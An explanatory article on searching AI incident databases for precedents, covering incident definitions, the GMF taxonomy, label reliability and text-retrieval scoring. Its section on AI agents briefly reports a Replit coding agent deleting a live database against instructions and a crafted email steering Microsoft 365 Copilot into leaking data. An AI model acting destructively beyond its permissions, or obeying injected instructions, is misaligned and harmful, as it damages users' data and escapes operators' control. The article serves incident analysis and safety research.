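# Finding similar past AI incidents to help explain a new failure

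## AI incident records and the search for precedents

An AI incident database records events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or is alleged to have done either. Mature industries such as aviation keep similar databases and use them to improve safety. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) argued that AI companies had no such collective memory and so kept making the same mistakes. After a new failure, an analyst can search the database for earlier failures that involved a system with a similar purpose or had a similar cause, and use them to list possible explanations to check.

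On 24 March 2026, a food delivery robot operated by Coco Robotics drove into a bus shelter in Chicago and shattered the glass. Coco called the crash a "rare, isolated incident" and opened an investigation, according to Futurism's *Shelter in Place*. An analyst would ask whether this had happened before and, if so, why. Two days before the Coco crash, a robot from a different company, Serve Robotics, had gone through the glass of another Chicago shelter, as GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports. Serve said that all three of its robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall, and it later changed how its robots operate near bus shelters, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*. The analyst could then hypothesize that the Coco robot's sensors also failed to detect the glass. This could be wrong, because Coco's robot may carry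 different sensors, or it may have detected the glass and hit it anyway, for instance because of a braking fault.

A precedent is a separate past incident that an analyst retrieves to help explain a new one, because the two may share a purpose or cause.

### Incidents, reports, variants and issues

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built mainly from news coverage, records each event as an incident and each article about it as a report. For example, incident 2 happened on 5 December 2018, when a machine at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a can of bear repellent and the fumes put 24 workers in hospital. The database lists 17 reports for this incident.

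*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these reports to illustrate the relationship. One describes a worker in critical condition and 54 others in need of treatment, and gives an "automated machine" as the cause. The other opens with 24 workers in hospital and gives a robot as the cause. The accounts are compatible but emphasise different details. A further report in the same record says at least 17 people went to hospital after the can "fell off a shelf", and its opening lines don't mention a machine. An analyst who had only that article might not recognise an AI failure, which is a good reason to read several reports before describing an incident to a search tool.

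*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), written by three of the database's editors and developers, formally defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The word "alleged" deliberately sets a low bar because the definition has to cover uncertain and incomplete reporting. A record therefore shows that someone has made a claim about an AI system, but not necessarily that the system was at fault.

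An issue, by contrast, is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. McGregor and colleagues borrowed the distinction from computer security, which separates a known software weakness from an actual exposure of someone's data. In their example, the AIID had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using face recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints. None documented a misidentification, and the reports stayed in the review queue because the database had no category for them. Classifying them as an issue would allow them into the database. The first documented misidentification would then create an incident, to which the earlier reports could be attached.

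The same kind of failure, such as a misidentification, could recur hundreds of times, and indexing each incident separately takes editors time and creates more classification work. McGregor and colleagues propose treating such repeats as variants. A variant has the same causative factors as a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same intelligent systems. Editors file it under the first incident of its kind and extend that incident's number, so a variant of the warehouse accident might be AIID:2.1. According to the AI Incident Database's page for the Coco crash, a variant doesn't need a published report outside the database.

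An incident has to meet all three conditions to count as a variant. The two Chicago crashes involved similar harm and perhaps the same cause, but the robots came from different companies, and the database lists the crashes separately as Incidents 1567 and 1568. If Coco's robot had hit a second shelter for the same reason, the database could have listed that crash as a variant.

These filing rules affect what an analyst can learn from a search. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to count harms from AIID records in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and found that some entries contain hundreds of instances of a harm, while others contain one. The number of search results is therefore a poor measure of how often a failure occurs. The field also has no agreed rule for counting incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,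 2026) lists as unresolved when a single incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

### The collections an analyst can search

The AIID opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it and either attach it to an existing incident or open a new one. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites the MIT AI Incident Tracker for a count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, ending at 1618. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page now includes Incident 1783.

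Editors also look for incidents themselves, so the database's contents depend partly on where they search. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press, which produced a dense cluster of Kosovo incidents. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Searches can also miss recent events because incidents are not numbered immediately. Both Chicago crashes happened in March 2026, but their numbers belong to the batch that editors added from May onwards. An analyst searching the numbered incidents on the morning after the Coco crash would have had to find the Serve crash in the news instead.

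The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software gathers news articles from Event Registry and groups those that cover the same event. In September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so, and the OECD shows an AI-generated explanation of why an entry is classed as an incident or a hazard. The OECD's definition of an incident requires that harm has occurred, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, whereas the AIID counts a near miss as an incident. Near misses can reveal a cause as well as accidents can, and an analyst who wants to find them should include hazards in an OECD search.

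AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a repository curated by hand from public sources, and it too accepts submissions from the public. Its scope is wider in that it includes controversies as well as incidents, and covers algorithms and automation that many people would not call AI.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker draws its incidents from the AIID and relabels them by cause and type of risk, which can help an analyst filter them. Because the two share the same incidents, a case that appears in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

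The newest and smallest of the five is the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which covers AI agents, systems that act through software tools and delegated authority. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records, academic demonstrations and the press. They collected 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. Every record needs a working source and a verbatim quotation that supports it. Leads without this support stay in quarantine, which held 52 at the time of publication.

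Many AIR records would not count as incidents under the AIID's definition. Only 184 of the 487 involve harm to a real party; most of the rest are weaknesses that researchers found and disclosed, or attacks they staged. Kumar and colleagues contrast two cases. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data, though nobody documented a victim. This difference is crucial for estimating risk but less important for explaining a new failure. A staged attack may even be the better precedent, because the people who staged it know exactly how it worked.

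### Three different searches

People search these collections for at least three purposes, and a result that is right for one purpose can be plainly wrong for another.

Report linking means assigning a new report to the incident it describes, if the database already holds that incident. Suppose a second newspaper covers the Coco crash. The correct result is Incident 1568. Returning Incident 1567, the Serve crash, would be an error, even if it is instructive. If the database has no record of the event, the correct result is no match, and the editors open a new incident. Names, dates and places are strong clues, and a person can usually settle the answer by reading both texts. This makes report linking convenient to test, because past editorial decisions supply the correct answers. Russo and colleagues built their study on 3,805 reports that editors had already attached to 815 incidents. They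 hope that automatic linking will also help to reveal failure patterns across related incidents, but their test measures whether a program finds the same event, so a high score is no evidence that it can find a different event with the same cause.

Unlike report linking, a search for precedents has to find a different event. Another article about the Coco crash may add useful detail, but it is not a precedent. The Serve crash is a good one, and the AI Incident Database displays it beside the Coco crash as a similar incident selected by its editors. A correct result is a separate incident in which the system's purpose or the cause of the failure is close enough to suggest an explanation that the analyst can test. There may be several such incidents or none. Some may match on only one of the two criteria. A delivery robot that tips over on a kerb has the same purpose as the Coco robot but perhaps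 a completely different cause of failure, and a cleaning robot that drives into a glass door may share only the cause. Precedent searches are harder to score than report linking because no editor has marked, for each incident in the database, which others have the same cause.

Loosely similar incidents are easy to find. For the bear repellent accident, the AI Incident Database automatically suggests one incident in which a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant and another in which a security robot rolled over a child in a shopping centre. Each involves a robot and an injured person, but neither title gives any reason to think that the failure resembled a machine puncturing an aerosol can. Readers can flag unrelated suggestions on the page.

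The remaining kind of search happens before anything has failed, when the owner of a system, or someone planning to build one, wants to know what has gone wrong in similar uses. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, the article that introduced the AIID, describes a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. A search for "translate" returned 40 reports, including some on incident 72, in which software translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them" and the police arrested him. The officer cannot prevent every mistranslation, but can insist that the network clearly label machine-translated text. A correct result in this kind of search is an incident whose harm could plausibly happen in the owner's setting. Its value is in the precaution the owner takes as a result, so the owner does not need to determine which technical fault caused the incident.

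Such warnings can come from a different kind of application. Partnership on AI also suggests that an engineer working on a self-driving car should learn from incident 36, in which a woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking after a system detected her picture on the side of a bus. Both systems have to distinguish a person from a photograph of one, but a search by purpose alone would miss the incident because one system catches jaywalkers and the other drives a car.

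There is demand for this kind of matching. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI risk in government, industry, civil society and universities, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are relevant to a particular operating context. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database published a case study on matching incidents to use cases. It opens with the claim that incident data becomes more valuable when people use it to prevent a recurrence.

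### The case-based reasoning cycle

Case-based reasoning is the branch of AI research that studies how to use old cases to solve new problems. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks before. If important symptoms reminded him, and not hair colour, he can use the earlier diagnosis and treatment to work out what is wrong with the new patient. They divide the process into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. An analyst can follow the same steps in order for an AI failure.

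Retrieval starts with a description of the new problem and ends with the best matching past case. In Aamodt and Plaza's account, the analyst identifies the features that matter, uses them to find plausible candidates, and then compares these more closely to select the best. For the Coco crash, the relevant features would include a pavement robot, a glass wall and a collision at walking pace, but not the robot's colour. Some programs compare only the surface of the descriptions. Others use general knowledge of the field to explain why two cases match. These take more work to build but can match cases described in different words.

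In the reuse step, the analyst applies the old solution to the new problem, either unchanged or adapted to the differences between the cases. When the problem is an unexplained failure, the solution is an explanation. Here, the analyst would use Serve's account to propose that Coco's sensors also missed the glass, adjusting the explanation for whatever sensors Coco uses.

An analyst can reuse a past case only if it contains a solution. CASEY, an early program for diagnosing heart failure, stored each patient's symptoms together with the causal explanation for the diagnosis. AI incident records often explain less. One classification of the bear repellent accident lists the nature of the problem as "Unknown/unclear". An analyst could easily retrieve that incident and still find no explanation to apply to a new failure.

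Revising means testing the proposed solution and repairing it if it fails. A physician, for example, checks whether the treatment works. An investigator at Coco could check the robot's sensor logs for the seconds before the impact, or drive the same model towards a glass panel under similar light. If the logs show that the robot detected the wall and kept going, the sensor hypothesis is wrong, and the investigator would next examine the software that plans the robot's movements. An outside analyst usually has neither the logs nor the robot, and may have to mark the explanation as untested.

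Retaining adds the solved case to the collection. Aamodt and Plaza also include failed attempts, along with the reason for the failure, so that nobody repeats the mistake. If an analyst applies Serve's explanation to the Coco crash and files it without revision, the next person to search will find two records that appear to support each other, even though the explanation in one was copied from the other.

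## Labelling incidents by goal, method and cause

Journalists describe similar failures in very different words, so an analyst who searches an incident database by wording alone will miss some precedents. Labels from a shared list help. If annotators label every translation failure "Translation", one search finds them all, whether journalists wrote "mistranslation", "garbled caption" or "AI blunder".

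The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) provides goal, method and cause labels for incidents in the AIID. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for public reports, which seldom reveal why a system failed (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022).

### Three sets of labels

A goal label gives the AI system's purpose, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition". A method label gives the technology the system uses, such as "Transformer Neural Network", the design behind most current language models, or "Collaborative Filtering", which recommends items that similar users liked. A failure cause label gives a technical reason for the harm, such as "Concept Drift", where the patterns a system learned in training no longer hold.

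Pittaras and McGregor keep the labels broad, so an annotator would choose "Clustering" rather than the name of a particular clustering algorithm. They also let annotators add a label when no existing one fits. The list can then keep up with new technology, but two annotators may invent different names for the same thing.

The goal is nearly always known, because a journalist can hardly report the incident without saying what the system was for. The method is often harder to establish because the company may not have published it, but an expert can make an educated guess if most systems for that task work similarly. The cause is usually the hardest to establish, since several faults can produce the same symptom. If a face recognition system identifies the wrong person, its training data may have included too few similar faces, the camera image may have been poor, or the operator may have accepted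 weak matches. News reports rarely contain enough detail to choose between these explanations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough for broad classification.

GMF therefore has annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known label is almost certainly right and a potential one is probably right. In July 2026 these were the most common labels, with the number of incidents for each:

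| Label type | Most often "known" | Most often "potential" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Autonomous Driving (37), Face Recognition (24) | Code Generation, Voice Generation, Image Tagging (1 each) |
| Technology | Visual Object Detection (74), Image Segmentation (50) | Convolutional Neural Network (39), Transformer (33) |
| Technical failure | Generalization Failure (68), Unsafe Exposure or Access (47) | Limited Dataset (26), Distributional Bias (25) |

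As expected, annotators were almost never unsure of the goals. More surprisingly, they seem to have been at least as confident about causes as about methods. Across the five most common labels on each list, they marked 32% of causes as potential, compared with 37% of technologies.

One likely explanation is that the common "known" causes are vague. A generalization failure means roughly that a system performed badly on cases unlike those it learned from. This fits so many recognition errors that an annotator can be nearly certain of it without inside knowledge. "Limited Dataset" is more specific, and an outsider usually has to guess at it. An analyst who searches for past incidents by known cause will therefore tend to find causes that are safe to assert but don't explain much.

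### The workflow, applied to incident 72

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate their method with incident 72. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted "good morning" in Arabic under a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer in a West Bank settlement. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, which led the police to arrest him and hold him for a few hours. The AI Incident Database's *Palestinian Facebook users* page lists 26 reports for the incident.

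The workflow has six steps:

1. **Label the goal.** The annotator reads the reports and chooses "Translation". This needs no speculation.
2. **Retrieve incidents with the same goal.** Candidates include incident 59, on gender bias in Google Translate, and incident 415, in which Facebook produced an offensive translation for the King of Thailand's birthday ceremony. If these already have GMF labels, the annotator looks at which methods earlier annotators chose.
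3. **Gather technical knowledge.** The annotator asks people who understand machine translation how such systems worked in 2017 and where they tended to fail.
4. **Infer the method.** One report in the AI Incident Database mentions only that Facebook used "its own proprietary algorithms". The annotator might infer a neural network from the other translation incidents and the experts' advice, and should mark the label as potential.
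5. **Search again by method.** This adds incidents in which a similar technology served a different purpose, such as a chatbot that misread a question.
6. **Infer the cause.** The annotator combines the reports, the labels chosen so far, the causes given for the retrieved incidents and the experts' knowledge.

Pittaras and McGregor write the fourth step as M | I, G, M_H, T, meaning the method M given the incident I, its goal G, the methods M_H in similar past incidents and technical knowledge T. The annotator weighs these four by judgement and doesn't calculate a probability, although the vertical bar comes from probability theory. Two careful annotators could reach different answers.

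The reports on incident 72 support at least two explanations. According to one AI Incident Database report, Arabic's many dialects make it particularly difficult for translation software. An annotator could infer that Facebook had trained its system on too little text in the man's dialect, and choose "Limited Dataset". However, Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"* cites the newspaper Haaretz, which reported Arabic speakers saying that the transliteration Facebook used was not an actual Arabic word. That would suggest a fault in how the software handled the spelling. The linguistics blog Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* calls this description of the mistake puzzling.

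It matters which explanation is right, because more training data could correct a gap in dialect coverage but might not help with a fault in processing the text. Both labels should stay "potential", and someone investigating a new translation error should test for both causes.

Neither label explains the arrest. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the police acted on it, and GMF has no label for that because it covers only technical causes. The most useful precedent for this part of the incident may involve a different kind of system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A search by goal would miss this incident, even though there too nobody checked the machine's output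 before the police responded.

Jiao and colleagues' labels wouldn't connect the two either. They assign each incident a single primary failure, the one closest to the harm, and classify the school case as a general robustness and reliability failure. They mention the missing human check as a contributing factor but don't count it. An analyst looking for precedents of this kind should search for the missing safeguard separately from the technical fault.

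### How many incidents have labels

By November 2022, Pittaras and McGregor had applied GMF to 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database. Their annotators were PhD-level researchers and engineers in machine learning and AI safety. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, and marked 51.3% of all labels as only potential.

The average of 3.78 causes per incident doesn't distinguish between causes that may have acted together and those that may be rival explanations, of which only one is correct. Two incidents with about four causes each also have around 14 pairs of labels that might match, so an analyst searching for similar incidents will often find one that shares at least one cause with the new incident, even if the shared label is a weak guess in both.

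Coverage later grew to about a quarter of the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) counted 188 incidents with GMF labels out of more than 750. The GMF page now gives counts for individual labels but no overall total. Mengesha and colleagues put the database at 1,460 incidents in 2026. If annotators had added no GMF labels since the count of 188, coverage would be back at about 13%. The true figure may be higher, but Sidhu and colleagues confirm that nobody has applied any taxonomy to the full database.

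The unlabelled incidents differ systematically from the labelled ones. GMF focuses on technical faults, and Paeth and colleagues note that many incidents have none. For example, when someone uses a deepfake to deceive voters, the software may have worked as its developers intended. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *incident timeline*, systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Yet none of these purposes is among the five most common known goals on the GMF page, and the fifth has only 15 incidents. Finding no precedents for a voice-cloning scam in GMF is therefore very weak evidence that none exist.

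Taxonomies also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods written before the transformer era would now put most incidents under "other". GMF's open list lets annotators add new technologies, but somebody still has to go back and apply them to earlier incidents.

An update from the AI Incident Tracker (2025) used a language model to label the primary goal of each system, with categories adapted from GMF. It also added a diagram of potential causes for each incident and a list of ambiguities and alternative interpretations. If the model's labels are reliable enough, an analyst can search by goal across many more incidents than human annotators have labelled.

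### How one wrong label can spread

In GMF's workflow, annotators use the labels of past incidents to choose labels for new ones. Later annotators then retrieve those new labels and treat them as further evidence, so a cause can come to look well established even though nobody has confirmed it.

Suppose annotators label six translation incidents, A to F, in that order. All six were caused by a fault in the software that prepares text for translation, but only the reports on F reveal this. A's annotator has no evidence of the cause and guesses "Limited Dataset". B's annotator, also without evidence, retrieves A and copies its label. The annotators of C, D and E do the same, and the label's apparent support grows each time, until E's annotator finds four precedents that all agree. F's annotator reads the company's explanation and chooses the correct cause.

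An analyst investigating a seventh translation failure now finds five incidents labelled as caused by limited data and one labelled as caused by the text-processing fault. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking the two causes are equally likely and treats each label as doubling the odds of the cause it names. The five labels raise the odds of limited data to 32 to 1, and F's label lowers them to 16 to 1. The analyst concludes that limited data is 94% likely to be the cause.

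B, C, D and E copied A's label, so the five count as no more than one independent label. Given equal weight, A's and F's labels would cancel out, leaving even odds. F's label deserves more weight, though, because its annotator had read an explanation from the company, while A's annotator was guessing.

If A to E are marked "potential" and F is marked "known", a search limited to known causes returns only F, and the analyst finds the right explanation immediately. GMF also asks annotators to attach passages from the reports that justify each label and explain their reasoning in a comment. The passages for A to E could describe a mistranslation, but none would mention training data, so an analyst who read them would notice that the label had no direct support.

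These safeguards have gaps. Pittaras and McGregor let annotators consider past incidents when choosing between "known" and "potential". With four precedents that agree, E's annotator could reasonably feel almost certain and mark the cause as "known". The copied guess would then pass the filter meant to exclude it. This wouldn't happen if annotators had to base the mark on the incident's own reports and technical evidence, and could use precedents only to suggest a "potential" label.

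Wrong labels are also difficult to correct. Paeth and colleagues describe how experts and editors can review labels and upgrade or downgrade them over time. Once F's cause comes to light, an editor could correct A's label. But GMF has no separate field for recording which incidents an annotator inferred a label from, so unless the comments mention it, the editor won't know that the labels for B to E depended on A and need correcting too.

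### Fields for AI agents

Goal labels work less well for AI agents, since the same agent might write code in the morning and answer email in the afternoon. An investigator needs to know what the agent could reach, what set it off and whether it acted by itself. Kumar and colleagues built their registry, AIR, around questions of this sort. Five of its fields are especially relevant to a precedent search:

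- **Attack surface:** the part of the system that was exposed, with twelve categories.
- **Initial vector:** how the event began, for instance with a malicious email. Kumar and colleagues group these descriptions into eight families.
- **Autonomy:** how freely the system could act, from an assistant, through a copilot that needs a person's approval, to semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems.
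- **Causal role:** whether the agent acted, someone targeted the AI system, a person acted on its output, or a tester merely drew out a response.
- **Guardrail outcome:** which safeguard was in place and whether the agent or an attacker got past it.

These fields can separate failures that look alike. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files after reading a web page with hidden instructions, a search by goal or by the damage done would lead to the Replit agent that deleted a live database. Nobody is known to have tricked that agent, so its failure may have little in common with the new one. A search by initial vector would instead favour cases like the one in which a crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Copilot deleted nothing, but text from an outsider redirected it, as in the new failure, which gives the investigator a specific explanation to test.

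AIR also marks failures in which no adversary supplied a trigger, which make up 92 of its 487 records. When nobody seems to have attacked the agent, it makes sense to search these records first. Searching them separately keeps the far more numerous attacks and vulnerability disclosures from crowding them out of the results.

A match on these fields doesn't identify a cause in GMF's sense, because the initial vector shows how the malicious instruction reached the agent but not why the agent obeyed it. GMF and AIR therefore complement each other.

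Some fields are also less reliable than others. Kumar and colleagues flagged the causal role as debatable in 113 records, or 23%, so a search on that field should include neighbouring categories. Guardrail outcomes are even less reliable, because public sources mention them so rarely that Kumar and colleagues left them out of their statistical analysis. AIR represents missing facts explicitly, and an analyst should not read a missing guardrail entry as evidence that the system had no guardrail.

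One curator assigned or settled AIR's initial labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked every record. Seeing the labels makes it easier to catch mistakes but harder to form an independent judgement, so Kumar and colleagues publish no figure for how often two people would choose the same label.

### How reliable are human labels?

Researchers usually test labels by having two people classify the same incidents separately. They then measure agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

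Pittaras and McGregor give no such figure for GMF. The closest evidence comes from Jiao and colleagues, who labelled 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. On a random sample of 150, agreement between two annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure. By convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. Agreement on failures was at the bottom of the tentative range, and Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional.

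The annotators disagreed most where the categories overlap, as with improper use and malicious use. More training might not help much. Paeth and colleagues report a similar experience with another AIID taxonomy, which classifies harms. Repeatedly revising the definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but could not eliminate it.

People can agree much better when they have inside information and fewer choices. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 incidents in the computer systems that run AI models. Engineers sorted the causes into four categories, including infrastructure failures and operational failures, using a rulebook that two raters had refined on a pilot sample. A second round of labelling on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. The sample was small, and the plausible range for kappa runs from 0.75 to 1.00, but the result suggests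 that people can label causes consistently when they have proper records, which an analyst reading news reports doesn't have.

### How reliable are labels from language models?

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is the largest attempt to label the AIID by machine. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the tool sends each incident to a version of the language model Claude twice. The model first summarises the reports and classifies the risk. It then rates the severity of the harm using only the structured facts, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to errors. It also writes a short justification for every decision so that a person can trace errors.

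Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. This is weak evidence about the accuracy of goal or cause labels, since severity is a different judgement. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read ten incidents, then formed a consensus to compare with the model's output. Ten incidents are too few to estimate the error rate of any single label. The tracker's *How is AI harming us?* page acknowledges that systematic validation is still missing.

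Mengesha and colleagues compared a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with people at deciding whether incidents matched two precisely worded questions, one about injury or damage from self-driving vehicles and one about chatbots and self-harm. A precedent search requires a similar judgment about whether a past incident really fits. The average kappa between the model and a human was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between two humans, so the model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another.

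Despite the overall scores, the model agreed less well with humans on whether the right kind of event had occurred in the vehicle cases. Its kappa with humans on that question was only 0.51, while the humans reached 0.80 among themselves. Mengesha and colleagues, who describe the exercise as a sanity check, used three raters for one question and four for the other, and ran one model once.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model applied the 24 risk labels of the MIT AI Risk Repository to company documents. It measured overlap as the number of labels both raters chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. The average overlap was between 0.51 and 0.76 for a model and a human, and between 0.48 and 0.64 for two humans. Company documents differ from incident reports, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the task rather than from who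 does the labelling.

Very high agreement scores deserve some suspicion. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified the work tasks involved in each incident, with a kappa of 0.76 against two researchers' consensus. The researchers then refined the instructions, ran the model again on the same 100 incidents, and got 0.97. Some of this improvement may be specific to those incidents, so a fresh sample would give a fairer test.

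Another approach is to collect several answers and take a vote. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify each AIID incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a category that the model consistently misapplies. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a vote among news articles. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the monitor classifies the event as a hazard. Two articles that rewrite the same agency story would count twice, but they shouldn't, for the same reason that B to E shouldn't have counted in the example above.

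The most detailed test of voting is in Lambros and Wilson (2026), *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. OWASP is a software security community, and its Top 10 ranks the main risks in software built on large language models. Lambros and Wilson had three models, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or mark them as out of scope. They recorded whether all three agreed, two agreed, or none did. A human reviewer then judged 1,200 incidents to provide an answer key.

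Precision, the share of incidents with a given label that were labelled correctly, varied widely between labels. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, but only 13% for weaknesses in vector stores, the databases that many AI applications use to look up text. An average across all 20 categories would hide this difference, so anyone who publishes machine labels should report precision for each label.

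Most of the labels that models applied poorly closely resembled other labels. For example, models often confused vector store weaknesses with poisoned data. Precision was 31% for the exposure of a system's hidden instructions, partly because attackers often expose these to write a better prompt injection, so one incident can involve both. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could fit three categories, and the human reviewers also found such cases hard to classify. When labels overlap, an analyst should search for all of them together.

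Models also need to be able to leave an incident unlabelled when no category fits, because a forced label becomes a false match in a precedent search. About 38% of the incidents in the answer key belonged to none of the 20 categories. Lambros and Wilson report that the classifier behind their 2026 ranking put every one of these incidents into a category, while another model they tested correctly identified 49% of them as fitting none.

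It's uncertain how far these results carry over to the AIID. Lambros and Wilson made 323 hand checks to measure precision, all on technical security records. None of these checks covered the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which consist of news summaries and so are much more like AIID reports. The reviewer judged each incident before seeing the models' votes but made the final decision afterwards, so the votes could have influenced it.

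An answer key based on public reports can also be wrong about the cause of a failure, even when all the labellers agree. Two people and three models may all read the article about the mistranslated "good morning" and choose "Limited Dataset". Their agreement would show that this is a natural reading of the article, but Facebook's engineers could still find that the fault was in the text processing.

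## Ranking incidents by the similarity of their text

Annotators have labelled only a fraction of the AIID, but every incident in it has text. A program can compare a new report with every record in the database and list the closest first, without labels. The two main ways to measure closeness are counting shared words and comparing meanings.

### Matching words

BM25, the standard formula for word matching, gives a record points for each word of the search that it contains. Rare words earn more points. Repeating a word helps too, but each repetition adds less than the one before, and matches count for less in a long record than in a short one. The score is a sum over the words *t* in the search:

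score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here *f* is the number of times the record contains the word, and *L* is the record's length divided by the average record length. The constants *k* and *b* are often set to 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(t) measures how rare the word is. In a common version, it equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of records and *n* is the number that contain the word.

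Suppose a database has 1,000 records, of which 50 contain "robot" and 2 contain "shelter". "Robot" is then worth 3.0 points and "shelter" 6.0. If an analyst searches for both words, a record of average length that contains each once scores 9.0. A second "shelter" in that record would add only 2.2.

A record of a very similar crash, in which "a courier bot" went through "the glass at a transit stop", would score zero. Journalists vary their words in this way. Some headlines in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 2* use "bear spray" and others use "bear repellent". Another, "Amazon warehouse NJ accident shines light on company's safety record", mentions neither the spray nor a robot.

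Word matching works best when the analyst has an exact and unusual term, such as a product name, an error message or the name of a court case.

### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The model has learned from large amounts of text which words occur in similar contexts, so "smashed" and "shattered" affect the embedding in similar ways. Two reports can therefore have similar embeddings even if they share few words.

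Programs usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

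Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a model embeds the report on the Coco crash as (3, 4), the one on the Serve crash as (4, 3) and the one on the arrest over the mistranslated "good morning" as (12, −5). The similarity of the two crash reports is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity of the Coco report and the arrest report is (3 × 12 − 4 × 5) / (5 × 13) ≈ 0.25. The program therefore ranks the Serve report above the arrest report.

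The analyst can't tell from the score of 0.96 why the two reports are close. They could be close because both describe delivery robots, are set in Chicago, or mention sensors that missed a pane of glass. Only the last similarity would help explain the failure, and the analyst has to read the reports to check for it. A shared GMF label at least shows what two incidents have in common.

### Scoring a ranked list

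Researchers test a ranking program by giving it searches with known answers. Three measures are common, and a single list can illustrate all of them. Suppose an analyst enters a new article about the Coco crash and the program returns these records:

1. The Serve robot that hit a bus shelter
2. A delivery robot that tipped over on a kerb
3. The Coco robot that hit a bus shelter
4. A cleaning robot that drove into a glass door
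5. The warehouse machine that punctured a can of bear repellent

Accuracy@K is the share of searches in which a right answer appears among the first K results. If the task is report linking, the only right answer is the Coco record in third place, so this search fails at K = 1 and succeeds at K = 3.

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first right answer, so it is 1/3 if that answer comes third. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over all the searches. With a cut-off, as in MRR@3, a search scores zero if no right answer appears in the first three places.

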